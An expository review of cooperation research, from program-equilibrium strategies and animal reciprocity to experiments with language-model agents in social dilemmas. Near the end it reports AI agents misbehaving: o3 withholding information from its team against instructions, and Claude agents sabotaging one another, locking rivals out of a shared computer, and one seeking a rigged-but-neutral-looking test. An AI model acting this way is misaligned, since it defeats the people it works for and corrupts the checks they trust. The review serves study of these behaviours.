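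This method requires much more of a program than text-matching does. FairBot has to represent another program as a mathematical object and search for proofs about it, including proofs about what is provable. No computer can search every possible proof, but Andrew Critch showed that a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to some large maximum length still cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues concede that such programs are often very inefficient. The method may also fail against a large neural network because, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, proving anything about the network's output may be difficult or impossible.

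### Simulating the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a much simpler solution, called the grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the whole program in five lines of Python.

When two grounded FairBots meet, each may simulate the other, which may start another simulation, and so on. But each run stops the chain with probability ε. If ε is 1%, a chain contains 100 runs on average, and the probability that it exceeds 1,000 is about 0.004%. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the move of the run after it, so both programs always cooperate.

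Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, except that it copies the opponent's move in a simulation rather than in the previous round. More exactly, it behaves like generous tit for tat, with ε as the probability of forgiving a defection.

A large ε keeps the chain short but makes the program easier to exploit. As with generous tit for tat, if ε is above 1/2, an opponent earns more by always defecting than by cooperating.

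The limit is lower if opponents can choose their moves at random. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p each time it runs. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's expected payoff is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

The opponent's expected payoff is 3 at p = 1, where its slope with respect to p is 1 − 3ε. If ε is above 1/3, the opponent gains by cooperating slightly less often. If ε is 1/2, an opponent that cooperates half the time earns 3.125. If ε is 1/3 or less, full cooperation is the best reply. Generous tit for tat has the same limit in a very long match. An opponent's cleverness doesn't change the limit, because the same program with the same input produces its moves in both the real game and the simulation, so it can affect its payoff only through p.

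The limits depend on the payoffs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) uses a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, which allows ε to be as high as 2/3. He also proves that the grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, although they work in different ways. Neither cooperates with a text-matcher, which defects against both.

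With three players, each run simulates two others, so it starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new runs. If ε is below 1/2, that is more than one, and the simulations may multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how many layers of simulation there will be. Their programs can then sustain nearly all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem with any number of players. They prove that no program that relies on simulation can achieve all of these payoffs without shared random numbers.

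### Seeing only how similar the other agent is

Agents may be able to cooperate without seeing each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study agents that see only one number, which measures how different their two policies are. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the agents might be able to tell that their designers used the same code base.

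In the simplest example, each agent has a threshold and cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one agent lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time, but the other agent observes a larger difference and defects 10% of the time. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the first agent gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from the other's, so it does better by keeping its threshold at 1.

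This result depends on the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 4, the agent that lowers its threshold averages 3.08, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. A different measure of similarity can restore the equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure, agents can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. The measure in their proof shows only whether both agents follow the intended policies, so it is close to text-matching.

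They also tested whether neural networks could learn such policies, using a more complicated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating was itself hard to learn. Two networks took turns adjusting their policies to do better against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting. Rewarding similarity is worthwhile only if the other agent already does so, so neither network could improve its results by doing it first.

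In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference between them and their opponent was small and to move towards defection as it grew. When the two networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff across all 28 runs was a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. Simple learners could therefore maintain some cooperation based on similarity, but they needed help such as this initial training to discover it.

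### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

Language models can read code without proving theorems about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model tested, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% of the time with every name in the code replaced by meaningless text. The models made more mistakes on strategies that involved chance.

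Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code. After each match, the agents could study the opponent's last program and write a new one. The programs inspected their opponents' code much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat. However, each match lasted ten rounds, so the programs could rely on ordinary reciprocity and had little need to read code. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have cooperated in a single encounter.

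In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) tested single decisions in which one player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally with a recipient or takes it all. Each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary English, and the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's document. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Glass paired nine strategies in every combination and in both roles.

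The winner, Mirror, shares with a recipient only if that recipient would share with it. It scored 59.1 points, against 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same 81 pairings, they agreed with the first model in 79 and 78 cases, respectively. Unlike cooperation based on matching text, this kind doesn't depend on exact wording.

Two features of the game favoured cooperation. Sharing lowered the dictator's score by only about 0.7 points and raised the recipient's by about 3.4, and only one of the nine strategies always took. The result also depended on the judge. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, as cooperation and defection seem to be for FairBot. Löb's theorem settles the question for FairBot, and the immediate cooperation settles it for the grounded version. For Mirror, the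 language models settled it by choosing to share, which Glass describes as a feature of the setting and not of the strategy.

### Whether the displayed code is the code being run

All these methods assume that the code or strategy a player displays is the one it uses. A cheat could display the text-matching program, run one that always defects, and earn 5. One might object that the simplicity of these programs is misleading, because the hard part is verifying what the other side is running.

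Verification needn't be perfect to remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose a check exposes a false display with probability v, and the other player defects whenever it does. The cheat then expects 5(1 − v) + v, or 5 − 4v, compared with 3 for honesty. Cheating therefore gains nothing if the check catches at least half of all cheats (v ≥ 1/2).

Verification doesn't have to require intelligence from the agents either. In Tennenholtz's model, both players give their programs to one computer, which compares the files and then runs them, so a player can't show one program and run another. Glass's language model serves the same purpose when it applies each strategy as written. Cooper and colleagues suggest that such games could also describe smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. The players must be able to trust whoever runs the programs, but the programs can be very simple.

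The objection is much stronger when each side runs its own system on its own machines. Oesterheld and colleagues consider full transparency rare in practice, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list their assumption of perfect transparency as a limitation. Proposals for advanced AI systems to coordinate by reading each other's code therefore depend on reliably checking what code each one runs. Agents that observe only how similar they are to each other need to disclose less, but they still need a measure of similarity that neither can falsify.

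A program's simplicity also doesn't show how much intelligence was needed to invent it. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that program equilibrium requires the players who submit the programs to be rational, and doesn't explain how a program could work out such a strategy itself. The grounded FairBot is only a few lines long, but Oesterheld published it 34 years after McAfee described the text-matching program.

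## Evidence from animals and people that cooperation draws on intelligence

Stevens and Hauser (2004), in *Why be nice?*, argued that reciprocity is rare and perhaps absent outside our own species because it is too mentally demanding for most animals. A program can run a cooperative rule such as tit for tat exactly as written, but an animal has to rely on a brain that forgets, miscounts and prefers food now to food later.

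### Why reciprocity might be hard

Stevens and Hauser use "reciprocity" to mean unrelated animals taking turns helping each other, each giving something up now for a return later. This excludes most animal cooperation, such as hunting together for an immediate gain or helping relatives. Helping an unrelated animal benefits the helper only if that animal returns the favour, so the helper must recognise its partner, remember what the partner did, judge whether the return was adequate and resist the immediate reward for cheating.

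Patience is the easiest of these requirements to measure. Psychologists often describe the present value of a delayed reward as A/(1 + kD), where A is the reward's amount, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Stevens and Hauser give estimates for k of 0.67 per second for pigeons, 0.17 per second for rats and 0.014 per month for people.

These figures imply very different limits on cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that defects once against tit for tat and then cooperates again gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round. Defecting is therefore worthwhile if the wait between rounds reduces a payoff's value by more than a third. A payoff loses a third of its value after about 0.75 seconds for a pigeon, 3 seconds for a rat and three years for a person. The comparison is rough because the experiments used money with people and food with animals.

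An experiment with blue jays supports the argument about patience. David Stephens and colleagues had jays play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by hopping onto one of two perches, against a stooge bird that either played tit for tat or always defected. In some sessions the jays got their food after every round, and in others it piled up in a transparent tube over several rounds. The jays cooperated consistently only when the food accumulated and the stooge played tit for tat. Impatience had kept them from cooperating consistently with the same stooge when they were fed after every round, and changing the apparatus was enough to overcome it.

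In another experiment, cotton-top tamarins could pull a tool that gave food only to their partner. They pulled often for partners that always pulled for them and seldom for partners that never did. But they pulled less than half the time overall, and less often as each game went on.

Stevens and Hauser also think that animals must be able to count, or a partner could take four apples and return one. Animals can count precisely only up to about four. This limit matters when exchanges vary in size, but tit for tat only has to distinguish helping from not helping.

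### Exchange with little or no brain

Stevens and Duque (2016), in *The psychology of reciprocal altruism*, note that different forms of reciprocity require different psychological abilities, and some require very few.

Rats can reciprocate without recognising individuals. Claudia Rutte and Michael Taborsky trained rats to pull a stick that delivered food to a partner. They reported in 2007 that rats pulled more often for a stranger if other rats had recently helped them. The rule "help if someone has helped you" requires only a trace of recent experience. But a helper benefits only if the help is eventually returned to it, which is more likely in a small group.

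Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, called clients. They prefer to eat the client's protective mucus, which harms the client. A client that feels a bite can immediately chase the cleaner or swim away, so it needs little memory. Cleaners stay at fixed sites, so a client can also avoid a bad cleaner by avoiding its site.

The cleaner does need some restraint. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter offered cleaners plates with two foods and took the plate away, or chased the fish with it, whenever a cleaner ate the food it preferred. The cleaners learned to eat more of the other food. The penalty came within seconds, so they didn't need to look far ahead. Still, adult cleaners outperformed capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orangutans in a 2012 feeding test modelled on cleaners' dealings with clients, though their skill seems to be specific to this kind of problem.

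Plants engage in conditional exchange without a nervous system. Soybeans feed bacteria in their roots, which supply nitrogen in return. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues replaced the nitrogen in the air around some roots so that the bacteria there could supply none, and those bacteria reproduced less. In 2011 Kiers and others reported that plants send more sugar to fungi that deliver more phosphorus, and that the fungi deliver more phosphorus to roots that supply more sugar. The partners are in physical contact and exchange goods continuously, so neither has to recognise the other or remember what it is owed.

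Microbes can also exchange goods. In 2007 Wenying Shou and colleagues described two engineered yeast strains that could grow together because each released a nutrient the other needed. Unlike the plants, these yeasts could not withhold nutrients from a cheat.

These cases refute the general claim that exchange between unrelated organisms requires cognition. They are weaker evidence against Stevens and Hauser's claim, which concerns animals that move around, deal with several partners and wait for favors to be returned. Reciprocity may be less rare among such animals than Stevens and Hauser thought. They considered earlier reports on vampire bats and other animals inconclusive because it was unclear what the animals gave up and gained. In 2013 Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson reported that the amount of food a captive vampire bat had received from another predicted how much it gave in return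 far better than kinship did.

### Interfering with people's memory

In 1998 Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind tested whether people need memory to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some participants played without interruption, while others had to search for matching pairs among 32 cards between rounds. According to Stevens and Hauser, uninterrupted players tended to use strategies like win-stay, lose-shift, and interrupted players tended to use a generous version of tit for tat. Overall outcomes did not differ between the two groups.

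Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014), in *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, also found that the interrupted players recalled earlier rounds less well, and that players who used win-stay, lose-shift cooperated and earned more. Losing some memory therefore changed how people cooperated more than whether they did, as they switched to the less demanding rule.

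*The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner’s dilemma* (2015) found that people used their strategies less well when they had to keep updating what they held in memory, but not when they only had to retain it. This makes sense because a tit-for-tat player has to replace the remembered move with a new one every round.

Studies of distraction have found different effects on cooperation. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game*, found that people who had to classify tones while playing cooperated and punished less. Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016), in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, had found no such effect when players moved in turn.

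Spare memory can also help people exploit the end of a game. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe a four-player experiment by John Duffy and Smith in which some people had to remember a seven-digit number and others a two-digit number. Those with the shorter number tended to cooperate more in early rounds but moved faster towards joint defection in the last five, though the evidence for this was weak.

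### Groups sorted by intelligence test

A more direct test is to compare groups that differ in measured intelligence. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students at the University of Warwick the Raven test, which asks people to complete visual patterns. They split the students at the median score, and each half returned separately two days later to play repeated games, each with a new partner. The researchers didn't tell the students how the groups were formed, and hardly any guessed.

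In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 50, 48, 25 and 12, and the continuation probability was 0.75. At these values, conditional cooperation earns more than constant defection if more than about 16% of the other players also cooperate conditionally. Players in the high-scoring and low-scoring sessions cooperated about equally often in the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring sessions and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones.

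The students also played the stag hunt and two versions of the battle of the sexes. In the battle of the sexes, players earn something only if they coordinate, but each prefers a different outcome, so the fair solution is to take turns. The second version adds a compromise worth 48 to each player.

| Game | Immediate gain from breaking a good arrangement | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, δ = 0.75 | 2 points | 80–90% cooperation against about 40% |
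| Prisoner's dilemma, δ = 0.5 | 2 points | None, except in one high-scoring session |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | 4 points | High scorers compromised more |
| Stag hunt | None | None |
| Battle of the sexes | None | None in overall coordination, though high scorers took turns more |

High scorers usually cooperated little when games were likely to be short, so they were not simply more generous. The gap appeared when players had to give up a small immediate gain to protect a larger future one, and games were likely to last long enough to make this clearly worthwhile.

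Proto and colleagues attribute much of the gap to errors. They count defecting right after a round of mutual cooperation as an error, because it is not the best move under any of the strategies they identified. Players made this error about 2.5% of the time, and low scorers made it more often. Psychologists call such lapses goal neglect, in which a person knows a rule and can even state it but fails to apply it. Each lapse invites retaliation, so a small difference in error rates can grow into a large difference in cooperation.

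Low scorers also chose strategies with lower expected payoffs. In the last five games, about 44% of them always defected, which had an expected payoff of 29 points a round, compared with 36 for conditional cooperation against the same opponents. High scorers played faster and so had more practice, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. After similar numbers of rounds, 21% of high scorers and 43% of low scorers always defected.

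Even the low scorers were university students who could certainly understand tit for tat. A two-state automaton would have cooperated more reliably than they did. The experiment therefore shows that intelligence helps people discover a cooperative strategy and stick to it, but not that the strategy itself requires much intelligence.

### Mixed groups and wider comparisons

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran a similar experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg, about half of them in groups that mixed high and low scorers. In the first 20 games, people cooperated about 22% less often in the low-scoring groups than in the mixed ones, and about 10% more often in the high-scoring groups. After those games, the difference between the high-scoring and mixed groups disappeared. Mixing raised average earnings, with low scorers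 earning more and high scorers less.

High scorers also played more harshly in mixed groups, where they were less likely to cooperate after a partner defected. To explain this, Proto and colleagues model strategies as automata with one or two states, which players operate with occasional errors. As errors become more common in the model, harsher strategies do better, and eventually only constant defection survives. Grim trigger and tit for tat become less valuable when players lose track of their state, which can't happen with constant defection because it has only one state.

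When an experimenter introduces errors, people instead become more lenient, possibly because punishing a partner can't prevent errors the partner didn't cause.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that disclosing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower intelligence.

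Comparisons between universities show the same pattern as the sorted groups. Jones (2008) combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from 1959 to 2003 in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their school's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. But universities differ in many other ways, such as their students' backgrounds, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that compares otherwise similar groups.

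Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that in a game of exactly ten rounds, pairs with a higher average Raven score cooperated more. Players who reason by backward induction would defect in every round of such a game, so the high-scoring pairs evidently didn't reason that way. The earlier results they review are mixed. One study of twins found a correlation of 0.31 between a pair's average intelligence and joint cooperation, while another found a correlation of only 0.1, which could have been due to chance. Two other studies found no clear link between a person's test score and that person's own cooperation.

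Intelligence may reduce cooperation when players meet only once, as *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports. But trainee truck drivers with higher scores on the Raven reasoning test were more willing to trust a stranger with money in a single exchange.

### Whether cooperation selects for intelligence

Even if intelligent species cooperate more, cooperation may have come first and favoured the evolution of intelligence. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, tested whether this could happen by simulating populations of 50 small neural networks, which played a repeated prisoner's dilemma or snowdrift game against one another for 50,000 generations. Each network used both players' last payoffs to set its probability of cooperating. Mutations could give it up to ten nodes for computation and ten for memory,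 but each node reduced its chance of reproducing. A network with no such nodes either always cooperated or always defected.

Selection favoured larger networks most strongly when cooperation was rising above the equilibrium level for a single encounter, which is zero in the prisoner's dilemma and about a quarter in this snowdrift game. Networks that could respond to their opponents then had an advantage because they could direct their cooperation towards other cooperators. Selection could also favour still more complex strategies that outwitted existing complex ones. Some networks, for example, cooperated at first and then defected.

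In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated less on average, with a rank correlation of −0.23. In the snowdrift game, the correlation was positive but close to zero. But populations with larger networks reached greater extremes of both cooperation and defection.

McNally and colleagues connect these results to the observation that the most cooperative species seem to have either very limited cognition, like microbes and social insects, or exceptional intelligence, like humans and some whales and birds. Kinship and ecological conditions explain cooperation in the simpler species. Close kinship may hold back the evolution of intelligence, because animals surrounded by relatives can help everyone without judging their partners.

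The simulation shows that cooperation can select for intelligence, but not that it did so in our ancestors. *Collaboration leads to cooperation on sparse networks* describes a related conjecture that humans' social and cooperative way of life created the conditions for sophisticated thinking to evolve.

### What carries over to artificial agents

Many of the limits that Stevens and Hauser describe don't apply to software. A program can reliably store each partner's last move, and its designer can set its patience, as Calvano and colleagues did for their pricing algorithms. Even if reciprocity is too demanding for most animals, artificial agents may not need general intelligence for it.

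But more memory and patience don't always increase cooperation. In simulations by Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel (*Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*), societies on a network cooperated more when their members had very limited memory. In Leibo and colleagues' video games, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more.

Recognising partners can also be harder for software than for animals. A program can identify a partner by an account name or a cryptographic key, but the partner's operator may be able to open a new account after the partner cheats, whereas a cleaner fish can't change its identity so easily. Whoever runs the system has to provide reliable identities, and a more intelligent agent can't make up for their absence just by remembering more.

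Designers can't give an agent judgement as easily as memory. The jays had two perches and the students had two options, so they didn't have to work out which actions were available. An agent in a less controlled setting may have to decide which of many actions would help its partner, or whether a late delivery was a defection or an accident. Kleiman-Weiner's agents handled varied games by modelling the other players, which takes much more than memory.

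## Experiments with language model agents of differing capability

Language models can interpret a dilemma described in ordinary words, so researchers can test models of differing capability on the same dilemma without programming a strategy for each. Early comparisons had conflicting results on whether more capable models cooperate better.

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model repeatedly harvest a shared resource that they can exhaust. Only the largest and most powerful models ever kept the resource from running out, and even the best of them had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was key to success. Weaker models may have failed because they didn't foresee the long-term effect of their harvests, but a designer can supply that foresight in the prompt. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate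 or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt that tells each agent how much everyone can take before the resource starts to shrink.

Other researchers soon found that reasoning could reduce cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. o1 cooperated less and did less to punish players who didn't cooperate. In groups of four that mixed the two models, o1 reduced the group's cooperation and earnings. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models became free riders in public goods games, in which players fund a shared benefit.

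These results are compatible because foresight benefits agents differently in the two kinds of game. In GovSim, an agent that takes too much destroys its own future income. In a public goods game, a player that keeps its money always earns more in that round, and it loses later only if the others respond.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four social dilemmas, first without and then with mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points.

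Three of the games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game in which an investor relies on a partner to share the proceeds. The fourth was the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name an amount from $2 to $5. If they name the same amount, both receive it. Otherwise, the player who named the lower amount receives that amount plus $2, and the other receives that amount minus $2. Each player therefore gains by naming slightly less than the other, until both name $2.

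The recent models nearly always defected when they played once with no mechanism, whether they were large or small and whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed only about 20% of the time. Reasoning alone therefore can't explain the low cooperation that Li and Shirado observed. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train all their models, including those that don't reason, on text produced by reasoning models.

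The models were told to maximise their own points, and none of the four games has a cooperative equilibrium when played once, so this defection doesn't show that they are bad at cooperating. The mechanisms are a better test, because Tewolde and colleagues prove that each one makes full cooperation possible in equilibrium.

Under repetition, a model had an 80% chance after each round of playing the same partner again, and it saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, it played a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. In one version, it also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners.

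The other two mechanisms work in a single encounter. A mediator chooses moves for the players who delegate to it, following rules everyone can see. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then gets the same payoff as one who submits the text-matching program.

Contracts commit the players to payments that depend on their moves. Suppose a player that defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3 points. The defector then gets 2 points instead of 5, and the cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Cooperating is now the better move whatever the other player does.

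The table shows how much of the gain from cooperation the models achieved across all four games, where 0% is what they earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the mix of models changed according to the replicator equation.

| Mechanism | With all models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
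| Reputation | 23% to 32% | No simulation |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Simple strategies can sustain full cooperation under every mechanism, so the differences in the first column reflect whether agents found these strategies. Contracts may have done best because they leave little to discover. Each agent proposed a contract and the group voted, so the group often needed only one agent intelligent enough to propose a good contract. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as any other move, whatever the other agents did. Once a group adopted a contract, its members had an easy decision.

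With mediation, GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the cooperative gain and Qwen3-30B 58%, while the other four models achieved between 76% and 87%. Both of these weaker models often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that a move was the best one and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Cooperation was nearly total after selection partly because such models had disappeared. The simulation couldn't produce new strategies, so it doesn't show whether cooperation would survive an opponent designed to exploit it.

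But capability didn't fully determine the results. Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well with and without reasoning under repetition (63% and 65%) and mediation (87% and 85%). Under reputation, Qwen3-30B had the highest average, although the results varied too much to rank the models with confidence. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous and achieved 56%, while Gemini without reasoning achieved 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments.

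Reputation did worst partly because the models used the records badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one with no record. Showing them more of the record, including the behaviour of past partners, reduced cooperation further. People seem to judge reputations by simpler rules, and experiments suggest they give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity.

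### Cooperation that ignores the incentives

A high rate of cooperation doesn't necessarily show that a model understands reciprocity. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners changed, as reciprocity would predict. Most of the models cooperated more than people did, but their rates differed little between the two conditions. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both. When partners changed, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, the largest drop among the models, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Unconditional cooperation like Qwen's is a habit instilled by training rather than part of a cooperative equilibrium.

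A learner much simpler than a language model sometimes resembles people more closely. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares language models' cooperation rates with the 20% to 50% found in prisoner's dilemma studies with people. Every language model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated. A Roth–Erev learner, which chooses a move more often the more that move has earned it, cooperated in 42% of rounds.

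The same benchmark let agents in a public goods game pay to punish others, which usually helps sustain contributions among people. Among the 11 language models, contributions fell furthest for those that spent the most on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. The correlation doesn't show whether punishment reduced contributions, falling contributions led to more punishment, or both.

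*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that more recent reasoning models are better than other models at telling apart dilemmas that look alike but reward different behaviour. Their cooperation also depended more on the other player's strategy and less on displays of emotion. This would help them reciprocate, but also recognise when defecting would benefit them.

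### Long records and further training

*The Memory Curse* found that cooperation often, but not always, declined when models saw more of the game's history. Seven models played four dilemmas that lasted up to 500 rounds. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more at every history length in the other 10. Llama 4 Scout, for example, contributed to a public good 82.6% of the time when it saw two rounds of history and 45.8% when it saw 80.

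Cooperation largely recovered when the researchers kept the prompt the same length but replaced the real record with an invented one full of cooperation, so the prompt's length was not the main cause of the decline. A single defection can provoke retaliation, and a long record keeps both in the prompt for many rounds. Asking the models not to reason step by step often made the decline smaller, so this reasoning appears to have strengthened the effect of past defections.

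The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to later rounds. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the four games, although all the examples came from the public goods game. Its scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming did not fall. This is good evidence that training can change how a model cooperates without making it more capable in general. It is weaker evidence that foresight caused the change, because 98% of the chosen examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate without learning to look ahead.

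Training can also reduce cooperation. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automated graders prefer. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven model families before and after this further training. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and saw either the previous two rounds or the previous forty.

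Seeing the longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point on average in the original models, 8 points after training on example answers, and 11 points after training on preferences or rewards. Most of the change came with the first training step, which teaches models to follow instructions. The trained models also cooperated less overall. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma with the longer record, the original models cooperated about 54% of the time and the fully trained ones about 10%.

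The original models were not necessarily better at cooperation. Their cooperation rate stayed near 54% whether the benefit to the other players was 2.4 times the cost of helping or only 1.1 times. A rate that stays near one half regardless of the payoffs could come from choosing almost at random. The gap between the original and fully trained models was also much smaller in a game like the stag hunt. When the reward for success was largest, the original models cooperated 87% of the time and the fully trained ones 85%. Further training seems to have made the models more sensitive to immediate incentives without teaching them to value reciprocity as much.

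Small models can also cooperate well in some games if researchers optimise them for a shared goal. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B, whose teams initially never succeeded at managing a common resource or at funding a public good that required a minimum number of contributors. Two optimisation methods raised the success rate to 72% and 85% in the first game and to 99% and 100% in the second, so the initial failures didn't reflect a fixed limit on the model's ability. Both methods barely improved team success in a stag hunt and a trust game, and they lowered total welfare in the trust game.

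### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of a model each hold some of 100 pieces of information and need pieces from the others to complete tasks. Agents lose nothing by sharing information, and every agent's instructions are to maximise the group's total revenue. In a social dilemma, a capable model may defect because it correctly works out that it gains by defecting, but that can't explain the failures to cooperate here.

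The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A simple program that did this completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The best of eight language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79% of that total. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. General capability, measured by people's ratings of the models' answers, had almost no correlation with performance (0.16), but with only eight models, a substantial relationship could easily have gone undetected.

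To test willingness to cooperate separately from competence, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered all requests, o3 achieved 95% of the maximum, so it could evidently ask for information and submit tasks. It achieved only 15% when a program made all the requests and o3 had to answer them. The researchers concluded that o3 was withholding information, and found explicit reasoning about doing so in the agents' private notes.

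The results for o3-mini make this interpretation less certain. The model answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version but achieved only 17% of the maximum when a program made the requests. A model that was unwilling to share should have refused in both versions. Some of the apparent unwillingness may have been a failure to keep up with the number of automated requests.

The remedies still differed between models. Spelling out the best policy roughly doubled the performance of models that had trouble carrying out the task. A small payment for each piece of information shared helped models that had been slow to share. The agents already had instructions to help the group, so telling a model to pursue a goal evidently doesn't ensure that it will.

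### Conflicting orders on a shared computer

The agents in these games choose from a short list of moves, but in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to work out for themselves that they were in conflict and what they could do about it. Three copies of a Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 for each model.

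All the models soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. In some runs, one agent won by force, for instance by locking the others out. In others, all but one gave up. Some runs ended in a truce that every agent accepted, and some never settled.

Mythos 5, the most advanced model in the test, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In a typical truce, the agents recognised that they had received conflicting orders, removed their sabotage, apologised and asked a person to decide. Some Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. The agent using Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers accepted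 the result and gave up their original orders.

Anthropic concludes that prosociality is independent of other capabilities, noting that Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace and that capable models can use force more quickly. This is good evidence that capability doesn't prevent aggression. But the final outcomes suggest that prosociality and capability are related, since the most advanced model almost always reached a truce and the older ones mostly didn't. Anthropic also attributes the older models' escalation to a recurring failure to consider the goals of others, which is a lack of ability to model other agents.

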